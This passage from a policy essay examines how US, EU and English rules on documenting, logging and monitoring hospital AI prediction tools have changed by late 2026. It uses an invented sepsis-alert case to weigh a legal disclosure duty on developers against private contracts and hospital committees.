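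Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the office's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the proposal cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, so the repeal didn't rest only on evidence about the descriptions.

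A large majority of the public comments on this part of the rule opposed the change. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters said the source attributes were meant for a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside staff. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about the proposal, compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison also supports the office's proposal, since many shoppers never read those labels. But a manufacturer that has to print the sugar content may decide to use less sugar. Nobody has tested whether vendors who had to describe their validation did more of it.

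ASTP/ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save software developers $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value. The estimate covers the whole rule, so the share due to the AI provisions isn't clear. The office had proposed removing 34 criteria, with estimated savings of $1.53 billion. The final rule removes 20 fewer, but its estimated savings are slightly higher. Unless the office changed its method, the 20 criteria it kept accounted for almost none of the savings, and most of them must come from what both versions cut, including the AI provisions.

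The office's calculation left out the cost to hospitals. In the proposal, the only cost it counted was $284,132 for the time an estimated 644 people would spend reading it. A hospital that still wants to know how a vendor trained a model now has to ask and follow up, which takes staff time. The US has roughly 5,000 community hospitals, so the yearly savings come to about $21,600 for each. If the repeal costs the average hospital more than that in staff time, it costs more than it saves, even if the AI provisions account for all the savings. Where one committee does the work for ten hospitals, the break-even figure is ten times higher. On those numbers the repeal might well save money, but the office never compared the savings with the cost to hospitals.

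Vendors gain. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, said it was pleased that the office had adopted several of its recommendations, though it didn't single out the AI provisions.

### When advice counts as a medical device

The office's argument that the FDA looks after the safety of algorithms holds only for the software that the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

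1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition writes the first view into law. The FDA interprets the condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised in January 2026. The software or its labelling should describe the intended patients and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the model. For each patient, the software should also point out relevant gaps, such as missing or corrupted data. To meet these expectations, a developer would need to provide a list of reasons, a warning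 about old results and most of a model card, so the guidance also gives supporters of the second and third views some of what they want.

Giving reasons for its alerts wouldn't by itself exempt the invented tool from regulation. The FDA doubts that a clinician who has to act quickly has time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alert at 03:10 about a patient who may die within 24 hours calls for quick action, so the tool is probably a device even if it clearly lists breathing rate and lactate as reasons. The FDA's clearance of eCARTv5 is consistent with this reading. A tool that advised a clinic doctor on next month's cholesterol treatment would have a better chance of being exempt.

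This condition is an odd safety rule, because developers who make a tool reviewable avoid the FDA's checks on whether it works. In the experiments on explanations, clinicians who could see a model's reasons often followed its mistakes anyway. The condition requires that clinicians be able to review the advice, whether or not they actually do. Congress had a practical reason for it, since the FDA can't examine every piece of software that shows a doctor a guideline. But because the condition depends on how a tool displays its advice, a badly calibrated tool with a clear display would be unregulated.

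Some tools that seem to need review also reach wards without it. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. The FDA's January revision favours developers further. Under the previous version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options usually counted as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Within a single year, the FDA narrowed what it checks and the records office dropped its documentation duty, partly because it was relying on the FDA's checks.

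Nonalgorithmic concludes that for many tools inside the record system the only federal minimum left is the nondiscrimination rule. Since May 2025, that rule has required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. Hospitals could find this in the source attributes, where vendors had to state whether a tool used such characteristics. After 28 December, hospitals still have this duty, but vendors no longer have to provide the information.

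Vendors that want to stay outside FDA regulation still have one incentive to document their tools, because to meet the fourth condition they must explain how they built and tested their models. This incentive doesn't apply to tools that the FDA already treats as devices, which have their own labelling rules, or to vendors that expect no one to enforce the conditions.

Language models make the fourth condition harder to meet because their written reasons may not reflect the actual basis of their advice, and a clinician who reviewed such reasons would not have reviewed that basis. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which creates no duties, and asked for comments on the technology's "unique risks" and its promise for patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). One workable reading of the condition would count only what a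 clinician can check against a source, as Duke's Scout allows, and not the model's written reasoning.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI by level of risk. An AI tool that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. EU device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial deterioration tool would almost certainly be high-risk. The same body can check the tool against both laws in one procedure.

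A tool that a hospital builds for its own patients may not count as high-risk under the Act. The Act's definition depends on the independent assessment, and EU device law lets hospitals make and use their own devices without it under certain conditions. The invented ward could then have fewer legal protections with a tool built in-house than with a purchased one.

Five articles matter most for a hospital prediction tool.

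Article 12 requires developers to build in automatic logging throughout the tool's life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the tool in use. The Act lists what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and the list includes the input data that led to a match. It gives no such list for hospital tools, so a developer could log the time and the score, leave out the lactate result, and argue that it had complied.

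Article 13 requires enough transparency for hospitals to interpret a tool's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, known risks, the inputs it needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs. They must describe the tool's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Supporters of the third view can accept that wording, because an opaque model with well-calibrated and clearly documented risk estimates might comply.

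Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a tool be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, since even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did much worse when the advice was flawed.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the tool, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months is short, because if the invented patient's family complained in the eighth month, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the record showing that the alert cleared when the lactate result expired.

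Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation. It applies when a hospital or other deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include triage of emergency patients. A ward deterioration tool is high-risk by a different route, as a medical device, so the invented patient could probably not use Article 86 to ask why she had reached 24%. If an AI tool had triaged her when she arrived in the emergency department, she might have been able to ask about that.

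None of the five articles binds the developer of the invented tool yet. The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, put that date at 2 August 2028 at the latest and set 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the third annex. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to device law that would move medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk rules would no longer apply to them directly. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now can't know which of these duties its vendor will face in the final year, so it is safer to write the logging and documentation it needs into the contract.

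### Evidence in court

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it risky for developers not to have records, though it doesn't specify which ones to keep. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

Suppose the invented patient's hospital is in the EU, and her family sues the developer because the alert cleared at 04:10. The family would need enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the nurse's note and the resident's account might provide them. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the expiry rule and the tests behind it, and could require it in an easily understandable form. The court would weigh what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.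 If the developer refused, the court would presume the tool was defective. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the family showed that the defect or link was likely.

Full lineage and a faithful log can now help a developer's defence as well as harm it. The developer might use them to show that the rule was reasonable and that the resident would have been late anyway, neither of which it could show without records.

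The Directive's disclosure duty has two practical gaps. It applies only to the parties to the case, so if the family sues only the developer, national law determines whether they can get the hospital's log. It also covers only evidence that a party still has. A family usually has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who made the product, but the AI Act lets the hospital delete its logs after six months. A hospital can close the second gap by keeping logs for as long as it keeps the rest of the chart.

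Which law applies may also depend on timing. Version 3.2 of the invented tool went into use on 1 September, before the new rules applied. If version 3.3 changed the tool substantially, a court could treat it as a new product and apply the new Directive. The answer to the investigator's question about which version ran at 03:10 would then help determine which law applies.

### England's hazard log

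England's rules for health software are older and more practical. Across the National Health Service (NHS), the standard DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use. Each organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log, a list of the ways the software could contribute to harm. Each must then use the log to argue, in a clinical safety case, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

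Staff write a hazard log before anything has gone wrong and revise it as they learn more, which distinguishes it from an event log. An entry for the invented tool might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An alert clears although the patient is no better |
| Cause | A lactate result expires after 24 hours and the tool assumes a typical value |
| Possible harm | Staff delay seeing a patient who is deteriorating |
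| Rating before controls | Severity major, likelihood medium |
| Developer's control | Keep the alert active until a new result arrives or a clinician closes it |
| Hospital's control | Teach staff that a falling score can mean missing data |
| Rating after controls | Severity major, likelihood low |

None of the 31 US source attributes would have prompted this entry. Somebody has to imagine the 04:10 run in advance to write it. Relying on this foresight is both the standards' strength and their limit, because a team won't record a hazard it doesn't think of. Before launch, the Bern team tested for the link between old lactate results and falling risk scores, but still underestimated it.

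The two standards also divide the work sensibly, requiring the developer and the hospital each to document their part. The developer knows the expiry rule, but only the hospital knows that its residents visit another patient first when an alert clears. However, neither standard was written for machine learning, and neither requires testing calibration on the hospital's own patients.

### Duties and features

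The table matches each duty to the feature that a team would build, and gives its status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Feature it calls for | Who must provide it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | Model documentation | Vendor of certified software | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| HTI-1 risk management | Monitoring after launch | Vendor of certified software | Ends 28 December 2026 |
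| FDA's independent review test | Reasons for each result, plain account of data and testing | Developer who wants to avoid device rules | In force |
| US nondiscrimination rule | List of inputs, checks by patient group | Hospital | In force |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Event log, contents unspecified | Developer | August 2027 or later |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Model documentation, stated accuracy | Developer | August 2027 or later |
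| AI Act, Article 14 | Interpretable output, ability to overrule it | Developer, with the hospital | August 2027 or later |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Six months of logs, trained overseers | Hospital | August 2027 or later |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation for the patient | Hospital | Probably not for ward alerts |
| Product Liability Directive | Records that can be produced in court | Developer | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
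| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Hazard log and safety case | Developer and hospital | In force in England |

No rule in the table requires a hospital, before it turns on a tool's alerts, to compare the tool's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. That check would have revealed the first sepsis model's poor performance within weeks. Article 26 comes closest because it requires monitoring.

### The case for a duty on developers

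Supporters of a legal duty point to what a hospital can't find out by itself. A committee can measure the invented tool's calibration with a few months of local data, but it can't learn from those data that the developer trained the model at six city hospitals, that it counted early transfers to intensive care as deteriorations, or that version 3.3 changed the expiry rule. Only the developer has this information. If it doesn't share it, the committee may see that something is wrong but not why, or whether the next update will make it worse.

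They also doubt that hospitals can bargain for the answers. Most hospitals get their models from the company that supplies their record system. Replacing that system takes years, so a hospital can't credibly threaten to leave over a missing paragraph on training data. Vendors may still give a large academic centre what it asks for, because they want its name and its data, but a 60-bed rural hospital signs the standard contract.

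The health department accepted this argument in another part of HTI-5. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria from certification, but dropped the plan after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter that welcomes the rule, reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to get those features into a contract. Gayed thinks it sensible to keep federal rules for security that buyers can't easily verify. But buyers can't verify a model's training data either. The office could reply that hospitals rely on security features every day, whereas clinicians made little use of source attributes. That difference matters, but the evidence about who read the attributes is thin.

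Public checks can also reveal facts that would stay hidden under private contracts. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the AI was wrong that often, since a system designed to approve only clear cases and pass the rest to people would produce the same numbers. But people can ask how often it was wrong only because a public body kept the records.

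Supporters also object to the timing. In the proposal, the office predicted that vendors wouldn't change their products when it removed criteria, because many had been meeting them for over a decade. That may be true for family health histories, but vendors had displayed source attributes for less than a year by then, so the practice was not yet established.

### The case for contracts and committees

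Opponents of a legal duty can point out that the office predicted large benefits but, according to Gayed, later said it had not seen any that justified the cost. The first sepsis model stayed in use after its faults were public. If hospitals don't act on a published study, they are unlikely to act on a form with 31 fields. The money spent on filling in the form might do more good if it went to local tests.

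The duty also didn't cover start-ups that sold separate alerts or hospitals that built their own. Gayed reports the office's view that the requirement affected a relatively limited group of developers. Supporters of a duty could see this as a reason to widen it. But a duty covering every tool would also apply to hospital data teams with undocumented models, and these teams are often the least able to pay for compliance.

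A fixed list is also hard to correct. Changing a federal rule takes years, but a hospital can ask in a contract right away for information the 31 items leave out, such as the version number. Tom Keane, who heads the office, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." The worry is reasonable, because a vendor that has filled in every required field can point to the completed list when a committee asks for more.

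Contracts can be more exact than any general rule. For the invented tool, a hospital could require that the vendor:

- give 30 days' notice of any change to the model or to the code that prepares its inputs
- run each new version silently until it has scored 1,500 local patients
- record the actual input values and the version number with every score
- keep those records for as long as the patient's chart
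- report how accurate an interpretable alternative was on the same data

The first two terms would have caught version 3.3 before it silenced the hypothetical patient's alert, whereas current US and EU law might not have.

Private bodies can spread such terms. Drummond Group expects that contracts and market demand may preserve some of the removed functions (*How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*). In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, risk and bias checks, staff training, ongoing quality monitoring, and confidential reporting of safety events. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing accreditation. If the Joint Commission later made part of it a condition of accreditation, that part would have nearly the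 force of law, because hospitals commonly use accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions.

### Whether hospitals can do the work

The case for contracts and committees depends on hospitals testing their tools. In a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals (39% of 65%) were therefore using models they hadn't checked for accuracy on their own data. The true share may be higher, because a hospital that had tested only one of several models could have answered yes.

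Hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models were more likely to test. Supporters of a legal duty would predict this pattern, in which the hospitals least able to bargain for a vendor's information are also the least likely to find a fault without it. Hospitals seem to know that they need help. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that in June 2026 the department's leaders summarised the answers to an earlier request for information, in which the health sector had asked for support with governance and with evaluating AI tools. The department finalised the repeal four months later.

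But the same figures weaken the case for a disclosure duty alone. A hospital with no analyst can't do much with a paragraph on external validation, and a nurse manager who reads it won't know whether an AUROC of 0.76 is good enough. A legal duty to disclose would mainly help these hospitals if another body, such as a regional network, a purchasing group or an accreditor, read the disclosures for them. That body could also run the local test, which needs only past scores and outcomes.

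A narrower duty would meet most of the objections. It would require developers to describe what only they know: the patients in the training data, the definition of the outcome, the inputs, the handling of missing values, and every change between versions. It would apply to anyone who sells a prediction tool, whether or not the tool comes with the record system. Vendors would not have to describe local performance, which they can't measure without the hospital. The duty would add little work, since a careful developer already has this information. If a vendor with 95 customers spent 200 hours on one such description, that would be far less than the 950 hours needed to answer 95 differently worded questionnaires at 10 hours each.

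That sum is also a reason vendors might adopt a common format, such as the Coalition for Health AI's model card, without a law. The disagreement is then over whether they will do so for customers who can't insist on it. Researchers could use the repeal to find out, by collecting the descriptions that vendors supply to a sample of large and small hospitals before 28 December and asking the same hospitals again a year later. If academic centres still receive full descriptions and rural hospitals receive none, the argument from bargaining power is right and a legal duty is the obvious remedy. If both still receive them, the office was right that the market would provide them. If both lose them and no committee notices, the hospitals were probably not using them.
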